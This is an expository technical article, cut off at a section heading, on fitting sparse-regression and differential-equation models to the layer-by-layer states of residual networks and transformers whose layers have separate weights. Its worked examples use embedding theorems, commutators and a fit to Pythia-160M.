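# Fitting depth equations to residual networks whose layers have different weights

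## Depth as time, and why separate weights make the equation change with the layer

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer computes an update and adds it to the layer's input, which is the network's current state. Deep image classifiers made the design popular in the mid-2010s, and the transformers behind current language models share it. Because each layer changes the state by adding to it, the layer index can be treated as time, and the successive states form a path. A depth equation is a rule, fitted to recorded states, that predicts how the state moves along that path.

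The methods for finding such rules come from physics and engineering, where the rule usually stays the same over time. A pendulum, for example, obeys the same equation at noon and at one o'clock. But in most residual networks each layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the rule can change at every layer.

### The residual update

Write x(l) for the state after l layers, w(l) for the weights of the layer that acts next, and N for the number of layers. Then

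x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l), w(l)),  l = 0, 1, …, N−1.

The added term, x(l+1) − x(l), is the step. In the simplest case, f multiplies the state by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, write this as W₂(l) Σ(W₁(l) x), where Σ is the nonlinear function. Every layer uses the same formula with different matrices.

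A network's weights are untied when each layer has its own matrices and tied when all layers share the same matrices, in which case w(l) becomes a single w. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) trains both kinds of transformer at equal depth. The untied model has 32 distinct layers and 25.72 million parameters. The tied ("looped") model runs one block of four layers eight times and has 3.22 million parameters. Its rule therefore repeats once per pass through the block, not once per layer, which matters when fitting an equation to it. It also matters that the model adds a learned vector at the start of each pass to mark which pass it is, so the computation receives some information about depth even with tied weights.

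Weights can also be partially tied. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) uses twelve layers that cycle through a set of weight groups, and varies the number of groups from one (fully tied) to twelve (a standard untied transformer).

### What a transformer layer adds

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: the original embedding of the token plus everything the layers so far have added to it. One layer, in the sense of one full block, makes two additions:

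y = x(l) + A(x(l), w(l))
x(l+1) = y + R(y, w(l)).

Here A is attention, which moves information between tokens, and R is a feed-forward network, which acts on each token's vector alone. The layer's step is the sum of both additions. The original transformer normalises the vector after each addition, so its layers don't have the exact form "state plus update". Many later models normalise inside A and R instead, so their layers do have this form.

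The complete state of a transformer is the whole table of vectors, one per token. The residual update is closed on this table, meaning that each layer computes the next table from the current one alone. Because of attention, a single token's next vector depends partly on the vectors of earlier tokens, which act as an outside input to that token.

### From layers to a differential equation

Euler's method is the simplest way to solve a differential equation on a computer: work out the rate of change at the current state, move a short distance at that rate, repeat. A residual network does arithmetic of the same shape. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, make the link explicit by putting a factor 1/N in front of the update:

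x(l+1) = x(l) + (1/N) f(x(l), w(l)).

Now place layer l at depth s = l/N, so that the network as a whole runs from s = 0 to s = 1, and write x and w as functions of s. Subtracting the old state from both sides and dividing by 1/N gives

[x(s + 1/N) − x(s)] / (1/N) = f(x(s), w(s)).

On the left stands a change in state divided by a change in depth. As N grows this quotient turns into a derivative:

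dx/ds = f(x(s), w(s)).

A one-dimensional example shows the size of the error. The exact solution of dx/ds = −x with x(0) = 1 is about 0.368 at s = 1. Twelve layers of step 1/12 give 0.352, and 96 layers of step 1/96 give 0.366. This example is well behaved because every layer applies the same rule. With untied weights, getting an ordinary differential equation in the limit also requires neighbouring layers to have similar weights. If the weights are initialized independently in each layer, the limit can instead be a stochastic equation, as *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* (2026) recounts.

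Trained networks do not usually contain the factor 1/N, and we can equally well treat each layer as an Euler step of size one. The choice only changes the units, so a fitted coefficient of −0.05 per layer in a 36-layer network equals −1.8 per unit of depth.

In *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) used the link to build new models by replacing the stack of layers with a differential equation. They made its right-hand side trainable and used a numerical solver to compute the steps. Fitting a depth equation instead means starting with an existing network and finding a compact equation that its states follow.

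### Autonomous and non-autonomous rules

A rule is autonomous if the next state depends on the current state only. For example:

x(l+1) = x(l) − 0.5 x(l)
From 8 the path is 8, 4, 2, 1, and a state of 4 leads to 2 at whatever layer it occurs.

A rule is non-autonomous if the next state depends on the current state and also on the layer:

x(l+1) = x(l) + c(l) x(l), with c(0) = −0.5 and c(1) = 1
From 8 the path is 8, 4, 8; from 4 it is 4, 2, 4. A state of 4 leads to 2 at layer 0 and to 8 at layer 1.

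In continuous depth, the two forms are dx/ds = F(x), which is autonomous, and dx/ds = F(x, s), which is not. The current state x determines the whole future path in the autonomous form, while the other form also requires the current depth s.

Untied networks belong to the second kind, as recent work states outright. Farid (2026) writes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, a survey from November 2026, that "the system is non-autonomous, since each block has its own weights." In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) make the same point about what they call the vertical trajectory, the path of one token's vector through the layers. They distinguish it from the horizontal trajectory, which follows the newest token at one fixed layer as the model writes. The same network runs for each new token, so the weights do not change between steps of the horizontal trajectory.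 Studies of "language models as dynamical systems" may concern either trajectory, and a result about one does not carry over to the other.

Separate weights allow the rule to differ between layers but do not determine by how much. Two layers with quite different matrices may still change the states that actually reach them in much the same way, so the difference has to be measured.

### Finding the equation by regression

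A layer of a language model has millions of weights, so although one could in principle read f off them, the resulting formula would explain nothing. Instead, one can record states and fit a short formula to them. *Discovering governing equations from data* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2015) introduced the standard method, sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy), which assumes that f needs only a few terms from a long list of candidates.

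Suppose the state has two coordinates, a and b. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Stack the observed states in a matrix X, one row per observation, and stack what each state turned into in a second matrix of the same shape. For a network the natural target is the step, x(l+1) − x(l).
2. Build the library Θ(X), whose columns are the candidate terms evaluated at every observation. With terms up to second order the columns are 1, a, b, a², ab and b².
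3. Solve "steps ≈ Θ(X) Ξ" for the coefficient matrix Ξ by least squares, one column of Ξ per coordinate.
4. Set every coefficient smaller than a threshold λ to zero, refit the remaining ones, and repeat until the set of surviving terms stops changing.

If the result for coordinate a is the column (0.3, 0, −0.1, 0, 0, 0), the fitted rule is "step in a = 0.3 − 0.1 b". Brunton and colleagues tested the regression on the Lorenz system, a three-variable model of convection with seven terms on its right-hand side. The candidate terms were all polynomials up to fifth order, and the regression selected the correct ones, with coefficients within 0.03% of the true values.

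Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* that setting the threshold λ too high removes real dynamics, while setting it too low lets in terms that merely fit the sample. They also advise bringing the columns to a common scale when the candidate terms differ widely in size, since otherwise a small coefficient may belong to a large and important term. The usual way to choose λ is to hold back part of the data and find the point where extra terms no longer reduce the error on that part enough to justify the added complexity.

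The size of the library is the harder constraint. A second-order library for d coordinates has 1 + d + d(d+1)/2 terms, which is 66 for 10 coordinates but about 2.1 million for the 2,048 coordinates of a mid-sized language model. In practice, one first projects the states onto a few well-chosen directions and fits the equation in those coordinates, rather than fitting the full library.

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) is the linear special case of SINDy. If the library contains only the coordinates, the target is the next state, and there is no thresholding, the regression finds the matrix A that best satisfies x(l+1) ≈ A x(l). The eigenvalues of A describe growth, decay or rotation per tick along particular directions, called modes. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2016) presents both methods as regressions of the same kind and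 extends the library to outside inputs. In its test on a predator–prey model with an external driving force, plain SINDy produced an unstable equation, while the version that included the force recovered the true equation almost to machine precision. A depth equation for a single token also leaves out an input, because it omits the other tokens.

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied DMD along depth to Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 36 layers. For each of 57 exam subjects, they ran 100 prompts and estimated a single matrix from all 3,600 layer transitions. Given the true state at one layer, the matrix predicted the next with an average relative error of about 18%. On five of the subjects, DMD had an error of 0.190, against 0.245 for the identity baseline, which predicts no change. Most of the apparent accuracy therefore comes from the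 state changing little between layers. Using the step as the target keeps this from inflating the accuracy, because a prediction of no change then explains nothing.

### Few ticks, many paths

Depth data consist of many short paths. Brunton and colleagues had 100,000 time points from a single run of the Lorenz system, while a transformer has perhaps 12 to 100 layers to serve as time points. Qwen2.5-3B has 36 and GPT-3 has 96. But each input gives a new path, and a researcher can run as many inputs as the computing budget allows.

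All these paths pass through the same weights in the same order. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe training in just these terms: many copies of one system run in parallel, and a common control signal, the weights, drives them all. For the fitting problem this means that a single layer supplies a complete data set of its own. With M inputs, layer l gives M equations

x_i(l+1) − x_i(l) ≈ Θ(x_i(l)) Ξ(l),  i = 1, …, M,

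and one can solve for Ξ(l) without assuming anything about the other layers. Someone with a single recording of a changing physical system cannot do this. Each moment occurs once, so a separate rule for each moment would have one observation behind it.

M must be large enough to determine the unknowns in each layer's equation. Fitting a separate full matrix for one layer of Qwen2.5-3B to 100 prompts would give 100 equations for the 2,048 unknowns in each row, so infinitely many matrices would fit perfectly. With 10 coordinates, a second-order library and 10,000 tokens, each layer has 10,000 equations for 66 unknowns per coordinate, which is ample. But attention mixes the tokens of one text, so they are not independent observations, and it is safer to hold out whole prompts for testing. Sesodia and colleagues did this when they trained classifiers on internal states, with 4,000 prompts for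 fitting and 1,000 for testing.

Measurement noise is the main difficulty in engineering uses of SINDy, but it hardly arises here because, as Farid points out, one can run a transformer millions of times and observe it completely. The remaining error in a fit comes chiefly from what the library and the chosen coordinates leave out. Data that cover too few of the possible states can also lead to a wrong equation. In a fluid-flow example, Brunton and colleagues got a cubic equation instead of the true quadratic one when they left out the runs that started away from the flow's settled cycle. One can choose a network's inputs freely, but the first 20 layers determine which states occur at layer 20. A rule fitted at that layer describes the layer's action on those states and may fail on others.

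### Four forms of depth equation

Engineers have long fitted rules that change with time. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* (2025) starts from x(k+1) = f(x(k), w(k)), where w(k) is a measured outside input such as a control setting. The residual update has the same form, but nobody can put millions of weights into a library, so the layer index has to stand in for them. There are four ways to let the coefficients depend on it, or not:

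- One rule: a single set of coefficients, estimated from the transitions of all layers together (a pooled fit), gives an autonomous equation.
- One rule per layer: each layer gets its own set of coefficients, estimated from that layer's transitions alone.
- Coefficients smooth in depth: each coefficient follows a smooth curve in s, such as a low-order polynomial, so that neighbouring layers have similar rules.
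- A few regimes: runs of consecutive layers share one set of coefficients, which changes abruptly at the boundaries between runs.

With 10 coordinates, a second-order library and 36 layers, one rule for all layers has 660 coefficients before any thresholding, and a separate rule for each layer brings the total to 23,760. If each coefficient is a cubic polynomial in depth, the count is 2,640. Three regimes need 1,980, plus the positions of two boundaries. The last two forms are related, as models built by Chen and colleagues show. Their models describe motion as a sum of fixed rules, each multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1 that varies with time, so the coefficients change smoothly if the gates drift slowly and form regimes if the gates switch sharply.

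Each of the other three forms reduces to the single rule when its coefficients stay constant across depth. Under plain least squares, they therefore never fit the training data worse than the single rule does, so a lower training error is not evidence that the rule changes with depth. The comparison has to use held-out inputs.

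## What one unchanging equation can and cannot represent

Even if F can be any smooth function, an autonomous equation dx/ds = F(x) cannot represent some input-output maps, and no choice of library changes that. On a finite set of recorded states, though, a flexible F can match every transition exactly even when the layers have nothing in common, so a perfect pooled fit may be little evidence that the layers share one equation.

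### Maps that no autonomous equation produces

Let φ_t denote the map that takes each state to the state the equation reaches after depth t. Together, these maps form the equation's flow. If the equation is autonomous, meaning that it does not change with depth, then applying φ_t and φ_r in either order gives φ_{t+r}, so the maps commute. The embedding problem is to decide whether a given map Ψ equals φ_1 for some autonomous equation.

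In one dimension, the simplest map that an unchanging equation cannot represent is Ψ(x) = −x. Kuehn and Kuntz (2023), in *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs*, point out that one path would have to run from 0 back to 0 and another from 1 to −1, so the two would meet at some depth. But solutions that start apart never meet. The same argument applies when the coefficients vary with depth. *Time Dependence in Non-Autonomous Neural ODEs* (2020) uses this map to illustrate what autonomous equations cannot represent and proposes depth-dependent weights as the solution, but they do not make this map representable in one dimension.

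A residual layer can jump over points that a differential equation's path would have to pass through. With the step −2x, for example, it sends 1 directly to −1. Sander and colleagues trained 300-layer residual networks on two one-dimensional targets. For x²/2, the paths through the layers were smooth and never crossed. For −x²/2, the paths were not smooth, and they crossed, which the paths of a differential equation cannot do.

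In higher dimensions, Kuehn and Kuntz prove that a smooth equation in the original coordinates, autonomous or not, only produces maps with a positive Jacobian determinant. This excludes mirror images. The map Ψ(a, b) = (−a, −2b), whose matrix is diag(−1, −2), meets this condition because its determinant is 2. An equation that changes with depth can produce this map, but an autonomous one cannot.

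If the equation is linear, dx/ds = Bx, its solution is x(1) = exp(B) x(0), where exp(B) = I + B + B²/2 + …. We therefore need a real matrix B with exp(B) = diag(−1, −2), which is called a real logarithm of diag(−1, −2). An invertible real matrix has a real logarithm exactly when each Jordan block with a negative eigenvalue occurs an even number of times. Culver gave this criterion in *On the Existence and Uniqueness of the Real Logarithm of a Matrix* (1966), and Gallier gives a more explicit proof in *Logarithms and Square Roots of Real Matrices* (2008). For a diagonal matrix, this means that each negative entry must occur an even number of times. Here −1 and −2 occur once each, so no such B exists. This is because the eigenvalues of exp(B) are the exponentials of those of B. Only a non-real number such as iπ has the exponential −1, and non-real eigenvalues of a real matrix come in conjugate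 pairs, so −1 would have to appear twice.

A nonlinear F does no better. Suppose its flow satisfies φ_1 = Ψ. Since φ_t commutes with Ψ,

Ψ(φ_t(0)) = φ_t(Ψ(0)) = φ_t(0),

so φ_t(0) is a fixed point of Ψ. But zero is the only fixed point, hence φ_t(0) = 0 at every depth. The equation therefore rests at zero, and near zero it reduces to its linear part dx/ds = Bx. Its map over unit depth then has derivative exp(B) at zero, while Ψ has derivative diag(−1, −2) there, and we have just seen that these cannot be equal.

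Even a flow that is only continuous cannot produce this map. Applying Ψ twice gives (a, 4b), which fixes only the points on the horizontal axis. The flow would therefore have to carry that axis to itself and turn a into −a along it, which is the same impossible one-dimensional case as before.

Two regimes are enough:

- for s from 0 to ½: da/ds = −2πb, db/ds = 2πa (a half-turn)
- for s from ½ to 1: da/ds = 0, db/ds = (2 ln 2) b (a stretch by 2)

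The state (1, 1) goes to (−1, −1) and then to (−1, −2). More generally, *Families of vector fields which generate the group of diffeomorphisms* (Caponigro, 2010) proves that, on a compact space, running suitable autonomous flows one after another can produce every smooth invertible map that deforms smoothly into the identity. A map that one unchanging equation cannot represent may therefore still have an exact description if the depth is divided into a few blocks, each with its own equation.

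### Identical layers are a different case

A tied network repeats a discrete map G, which can jump where a flow has to move continuously. N repetitions can produce diag(−1, −2) only when N is odd. With three layers, G = diag(−1, −1.26) works because 1.26 cubed is approximately 2, and the same construction works for any odd N.

If N is even, the first and second halves of the layers compute the same map H, so H applied twice must give Ψ. A linear H would be a real square root of diag(−1, −2), with eigenvalues that square to −1 and −2. No such matrix exists, because if one eigenvalue of a real 2×2 matrix is i or −i, the other is its conjugate, which also squares to −1. Gallier shows that an invertible real matrix has a real square root exactly when it has a real logarithm. The fixed-point argument also rules out smooth nonlinear layers, because H commutes with Ψ and so fixes zero, where its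 derivative would again be a real square root of diag(−1, −2).

| Map | One unchanging differential equation | Differential equation that varies with depth | N identical smooth layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → −x on a line | no | no | odd N only |
| (a, b) → (−a, −b) | yes | yes | every N |
| (a, b) → (−a, −2b) | no | yes | odd N only |

Fitting one discrete update rule to steps pooled across layers tests a different hypothesis from fitting one differential equation to them. In a network that makes large steps, the discrete rule may be exact even if no differential equation agrees with it.

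### Most maps do not embed, but finite data cannot show it

The example is typical. Palis showed in *Vector fields generate few diffeomorphisms* (1974) that few diffeomorphisms (smooth maps with smooth inverses) embed in a flow. Zhang's *The embedding flows of C∞ hyperbolic diffeomorphisms* (2014) describes the maps that embed as few in the Baire sense, meaning that they lie in a countable union of nowhere dense sets.

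A map Ψ cannot come from a flow if it swaps two points p and q and no other point near p returns to itself after two applications of Ψ. If Ψ came from a flow φ_t, then φ_t would commute with Ψ, so φ_t(p) would also return to itself after two applications. For small t, φ_t(p) is near p, so it would have to equal p. The flow would therefore never move p, which contradicts Ψ sending p to q. If the swapped pair attracts nearby points, a small change to Ψ shifts the pair slightly but does not remove it, so no map close to Ψ can come from a flow either.

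Checking that the linear part has a real logarithm is not enough either. Zhang gives a family of three-dimensional maps that includes (x, y, z) → (−2x, −2y, 4z + x²). Its linear part has a real logarithm, whose flow turns the (x, y) plane through half a revolution while stretching it. Over that half-turn, the quadratic contribution to z averages over all directions in the plane, so it cannot end up depending on x alone. No smooth autonomous equation therefore yields this map, even near the origin. An equation that varies periodically with time can yield it, by a result of Arnold that Zhang cites.

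These obstructions concern whole regions of states. *Autonomous Flows* (Liu, Lü and Zuazua, 2026) locates the exact boundary between what an autonomous flow can and cannot represent. No continuous autonomous flow can send each of two separate balls of radius δ into a smaller ball, of radius ε, around the other's centre. If one did, two passes would send the first ball into its own core, the ball of radius ε around its centre. By Brouwer's theorem, some point p of the core would then return to itself after two passes. The path of p visits the other ball in between, so it crosses the shell between radius ε and radius δ at some point q. Since q lies on the same closed path, it also returns to itself after two passes. But q starts in the first ball, so two passes must send it into the core, which contradicts its return to the shell.

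For finitely many points the situation reverses. In two or more dimensions, Liu and colleagues prove that a single autonomous equation can carry any finite list of distinct inputs to any list of distinct targets, exactly and in any prescribed time. Its right-hand side is a sum of p simple terms,

F(x) = Σ_j w_j max(a_j·x + b_j, 0).

They first build a smooth flow that moves the points round circles, and bend it so that the circles pass through the data. They then replace the smooth field with a sum of this form and correct the small endpoint errors this causes. Their upper bound on p grows faster than exponentially with the number of points, so the equation need not be compact. *Constructive interpolation and generalization rates for neural ODEs* (2026) identifies the same gap: autonomous models can interpolate points but cannot route whole regions (cells). A finite set of input-output pairs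 with distinct outputs can therefore show that a small autonomous equation fits badly, but cannot prove that an autonomous equation is impossible.

Whether one equation can represent a network also depends on which coordinates are recorded. The rotation dx/ds = −πy, dy/ds = πx carries (1, 0) to (−1, 0) in unit depth. If only x is recorded, for inputs with y = 0, the map is x → −x, which no differential equation in x alone produces. Similarly, if a network reverses the sign of one of ten tracked coordinates in a 2,048-dimensional residual stream and leaves the other nine unchanged, no smooth differential equation in those ten coordinates can produce that map, but an autonomous one in the complete state still might.

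### Depth as an extra coordinate

Any non-autonomous equation becomes autonomous on paper if one adds depth to the state. Replace dx/ds = F(x, s) by

dx/dt = F(x, s), ds/dt = 1.

The right-hand side now depends only on the enlarged state (x, s). The function F is the same, so its behavior at s = 0.2 can still be unrelated to its behavior at s = 0.7.

For a fitted equation, the trick amounts to putting the layer index into the library. The opening section's example multiplied the state by 0.5 at layer 0 and by 2 at layer 1. With the terms x and l·x available, regression finds

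step = −0.5 x + 1.5 l x,

together with the trivial rule that l rises by one. Written this way, the equation looks like one set of coefficients. It is in fact a coefficient −0.5 + 1.5 l that varies with depth, and one should report it as such. With powers of l up to N−1, multiplied by every other term, the "single" equation can reproduce a separate rule for each of the N layers exactly.

Kuehn and Kuntz make the same point about the proofs. The added coordinate increases along every path, so no enlarged state ever recurs and the closed loops behind some of the impossibility results disappear. With a single extra dimension, an autonomous flow can represent any invertible smooth map Ψ, through an old construction they use called the suspension flow. The state is (x, s), x stays fixed while s runs from 0 to 1, and the end (x, 1) is glued to the start (Ψ(x), 0). The flow only advances s, so the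 gluing contains the entire map. For x → −x, the glued space is a Möbius strip. We therefore learn nothing about a network's layers from the fact that it is autonomous in a space with one more dimension.

The extra coordinate may still be useful for modelling. *Autonomous-Flow-Based Generation* (2025) notes that going from d to d + 1 dimensions adds very little overhead when d is large. A modeller can also restrict how depth enters the equation. In what Liu and colleagues call a semi-autonomous equation, for example, only the thresholds b_j might change, each linearly with depth. This restriction is a substantive claim about the layers because it specifies which coefficients stay fixed.

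The looped transformer of Sesodia and colleagues has a clock inside the network, because it reads its depth from pass markers. In an ordinary untied network, the clock coordinate represents the change in weights from layer to layer, and no component of the network's state has to carry it.

### When the state reveals its layer

Leaving s out of the library does not fully solve the problem, because the layer may still be identifiable from the state. Suppose a scalar network has two layers and all its inputs lie between 0 and 1.

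- Layer 0 adds 10.
- Layer 1 multiplies its input by 1.5, so its step is 0.5x.

States before layer 0 lie between 0 and 1, and states before layer 1 lie between 10 and 11. The autonomous rule

step = 10 if x < 5, and step = 0.5x if x ≥ 5

predicts every transition without error. It has recovered the layer from the size of the state and then looked up what that layer does. Held-out inputs do not expose this, because they too lie between 0 and 1 and keep the two ranges apart. The rule would also fit perfectly if both layers really did contain the same switch at 5, so recordings of normal operation cannot distinguish a shared computation from two unrelated ones.

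If no state occurs twice anywhere in the recordings, a single autonomous equation in two or more coordinates can carry each state to its successor in one unit of depth, whatever the layers compute. This follows from the interpolation theorem of Liu and colleagues if we treat each recorded transition as an input-target pair, with x_i(l) as the input and x_i(l+1) as the target. The theorem still applies when one pair's target is another pair's input.

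Real fits use small libraries, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose one coordinate, u, grows steadily with depth for all tokens, as the length of the residual vector often does. A second-order library contains the product u·a. If the fit for coordinate a is "step = 0.2a − 0.01 u a", the effective coefficient of a is 0.2 − 0.01u, which falls from layer to layer because u rises. The pooled equation is then one whose coefficients vary smoothly with depth, with u serving as the measure of depth.

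If two layers shared one rule, the same state would take the same step through either. We can test this by giving each layer a state that does not normally occur there. In the scalar network, layer 1 maps 0.5 to 0.75, while the autonomous rule predicts 10.5. Layer 0 maps 10 to 20, while the rule predicts 15.

In a transformer, one can test whether two layers share a rule by feeding the vectors of all tokens before, say, layer 5 into layer 20 and comparing the steps the two layers make on those vectors. This requires no fitted equation. It is best to start with states that both layers encounter or nearly encounter, because training gives no reason to expect sensible behavior from layer 20 on a state far from anything it receives. A mismatch on such a state refutes a shared rule for all states, but the layers may still share a rule for the states that occur. Agreement on states taken from another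 layer is evidence for a shared rule that goes beyond what even perfect prediction of the normal path can provide.

### Layers that differ only in speed

There are cases where the weights differ between layers and one equation is still a fair description. The simplest is

dx/ds = c(s) g(x), with c(s) > 0.

Every layer moves a given state x in the same direction, g(x), and only the speed c(s) changes with depth s, so dx/ds = c(s)g(x). If we define a new depth τ(s) as the integral of c from 0 to s, then dx/dτ = (dx/ds)/(dτ/ds) = g(x), which is autonomous.

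Suppose g(x) = −x, with speed 1 in the first half of the network and 3 in the second. The total rescaled depth is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, so an input of 1 ends at e⁻² ≈ 0.135. The unchanging equation dx/ds = −2x gives the same output, but halfway through the network it gives 0.368, while the true state is 0.607. Rescaling depth corrects this mismatch because both equations pass through the same states in the same order, only at different depths.

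This form is easy to fit because it adds few parameters: in the opening section's 36-layer example, only 35 relative speeds on top of the single rule's 660 coefficients. It is also easy to check, because the per-layer coefficient matrices Ξ(l) should all be multiples of one matrix, Ξ(l) = c(l) Ξ.

The rescaling is exact only in the limit of small steps, and layers take finite steps. For example, one layer with step −x takes 1 to 0, but two layers that each have step −0.5x take 1 to 0.25, although the total rescaled depth is 1 in both cases.

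The speed also has to be the same for all states at a given layer. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, find that the direction of each token's vector turns at a rate inversely proportional to the vector's length. They set this inverse-length factor to one by normalising time, which they note is an approximation when lengths vary. Giving each token its own time scale would not fix this, because attention combines the tokens' vectors at the same layer.

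### Layers whose order does not matter

*From Embeddings to Dyson Series* (Chang, 2026) describes a transformer as an ordered product of operators, one per layer, and uses evolution under a single fixed operator only for networks with tied weights. When the weights are untied, a single operator can still replace the product if the layers commute.

Suppose the first part of a network follows dx/ds = Ax for one unit of depth and the second part follows dx/ds = Bx for another. Together they compute exp(B) exp(A). If AB = BA, this equals exp(A + B), so a single equation gives the same output, with generator A + B if run for one unit or (A + B)/2 if run for two. For example, let A double the first coordinate over one unit of depth and B double the second. These commute, and both the network and the averaged equation take (1, 1) to (2, 2). After one unit, however, the network is at (2, 1) and the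 averaged equation is at about (1.41, 1.41). So when A and B commute, one equation can reproduce the network's overall map, but not necessarily each layer's step.

If the layers do not commute, even the output is wrong. Take, writing matrices row by row,

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], B = [[0, 0], [1, 0]].

A adds the second coordinate to the first, and B adds the first to the second. Because A² = B² = 0, the exponentials are just I + A and I + B, and

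exp(B) exp(A) = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]
exp(A + B) = [[1.54, 1.18], [1.18, 1.54]].

The averaged equation treats both coordinates alike, but in the actual product the second coordinate is updated last, using the already updated first coordinate. The opposite order, exp(A) exp(B), gives [[2, 1], [1, 1]], yet the averaged equation is the same for both orders.

The leading correction involves the commutator, [B, A] = BA − AB:

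exp(B) exp(A) = exp(A + B + ½[B, A] + …).

Here [B, A] = diag(−1, 1), so the corrected generator is [[−0.5, 1], [1, 0.5]]. Its exponential, [[1.08, 1.22], [1.22, 2.30]], has the right asymmetry but is somewhat too large. The omitted terms contain nested commutators, and in this example together they simply multiply the corrected generator by 0.861. With that factor, one unchanging linear equation reproduces [[1, 1], [1, 2]] exactly. However, this equation is not the average of the two layers' rules, and its intermediate state doesn't match the network's. Starting from (1, 0), the network is still at (1, 0) after the first part, while the single equation gives (0.89, 0.45).

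For a generator A(s) that varies continuously from s = 0 to s = 1, the averaged generator is ∫A(s) ds, and the leading correction is

½ ∫₀¹ ∫₀ˢ [A(s), A(r)] dr ds.

Each pair of depths contributes the commutator of its generators, with the later one first, so the arrangement of the layers matters as well as the size of their steps. If ten copies of A alternate with ten copies of B, each at a tenth of the strength, the product is [[1.48, 1.17], [1.17, 1.60]], already close to the averaged result. If all the copies of A come first, the product is [[1, 1], [1, 2]] however finely one divides them. An averaged equation is therefore most reliable for layers that alternate between a few kinds of small update, and least reliable for a network whose early and late halves do different things.

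Mudarisov and colleagues separate two easily confused errors for a nonlinear residual update p followed by another, q. Write Dp and Dq for the matrices of derivatives of p and q. To leading order, applying the updates in sequence differs from adding both to the original state by Dq(x) p(x), the change in q caused by applying p first. Reversing the order changes the result by Dq(x) p(x) − Dp(x) q(x), the nonlinear commutator. Two updates can therefore commute even when applying them in sequence differs from adding both to the original state. In the matrix example, the sequence gives I + A + B + BA, while adding both updates to the original state gives I + A + B.

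They measured the first of these effects inside transformer layers, where attention acts before the feed-forward network. For each layer, they computed how much the feed-forward output changes if it reads the state from before attention instead of after it. They then let both parts read the same input in selected layers. In GPT-2-large, this raised the language-modelling loss by 0.02 when applied to the 18 least sensitive layers, and by 0.29 when applied to four of the most sensitive. The order of attention and feed-forward therefore matters much more in some layers of the network than in others. The experiment compares only the two halves of a layer and does not test whether different layers commute.

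## Choosing the state and coordinates: a fit to Pythia worked through

Fitting a depth equation requires choosing the state vector, its coordinates and what the equation should predict. These choices can make a linear rule look nonlinear, or layers with different rules look alike. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, fitted depth equations to Pythia-160M, an open language model with 12 layers and 768 coordinates per token, and ran controls that show several of these effects.

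### Whose state

The state is usually the vector of one token, normally the last in the prompt, because the model predicts the next word from that vector. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) followed this vector through the 24 layers of GPT-2 medium for several thousand 50-token pieces of Thoreau's *Walden*. Such paths are easy to collect, but each step also depends on earlier tokens, which this state leaves out.

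Taking the whole sequence as the state closes that gap. Farid describes the tokens as interacting particles, with attention as the force between them. However, in Pythia-160M this state has 98,304 coordinates for a text of 128 tokens, and the number changes with the length of the text. A fit would therefore need coefficients that all tokens share.

Quemy instead averages over contexts. For each token v in the vocabulary, let P(v) be the set of positions in the corpus whose next token is v. Then

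h_v(l) = the average of x_t(l) over all positions t in P(v).

For "dog", the sentences "he walked the dog" and "she fed her dog" contribute the vectors at "the" and "her", where the model is about to produce "dog". The path therefore starts from the average embedding of the words before "dog", not from the embedding of "dog". An equation fitted to such paths describes averages and may not hold in any single text.

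One also has to choose where to record the state. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) recorded Llama 3.1 8B before attention and again before the feed-forward network in each layer, which gives 64 states from 32 layers. The steps between states then alternate between attention and the feed-forward network, so a single rule for all of them would mix two kinds of computation. Many models also normalise the last state before turning it into a prediction. Sarfati and colleagues left this normalisation out of their paths, while Quemy's last transition includes it. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) adds three anomalies to control for: the first token position, sudden spikes in vector length, and a dominant first principal component.

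### The step or the next state

If the library contains the coordinates themselves, plain least squares gives the same equation whether the target is the next state or the step, since x(l+1) = A x(l) is the same rule as x(l+1) − x(l) = (A − I) x(l). Only R², the share of variance explained, differs. If a coordinate has variance 100, its step has variance 4, and the prediction errors have variance 2, then R² is 0.98 for the next state and 0.5 for the step.

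Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found this gap in real models in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*. Their linearity score between neighbouring layers was close to 0.99 in models such as GPT, LLaMA and OPT, but fell significantly when they subtracted the previous state. Kayal and Dashti's fit shows the same pattern. Their matrix explains about 99% of the next state's variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B, but its average error is only about 22% below the identity baseline's, so it accounts for about 40% of the squared length of the step.

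A threshold or a penalty on large coefficients pushes coefficients towards zero, so the two targets no longer give the same equation. Zero coefficients mean that the state vanishes if the target is the next state, but that it stays the same if the target is the step, which is the more sensible default for a residual network.

The copied state can also distort conclusions about the form of the rule. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed the matrix of derivatives of each layer's output with respect to its input in Llama 3.1 8B. A measure that equals 1 for symmetric matrices rose from about 0.04 in an early layer to 0.70 in a late one. After they subtracted the identity matrix, it stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The late layers had looked more symmetric because the identity, which is symmetric, dominated their matrices.

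### A basis that all layers share

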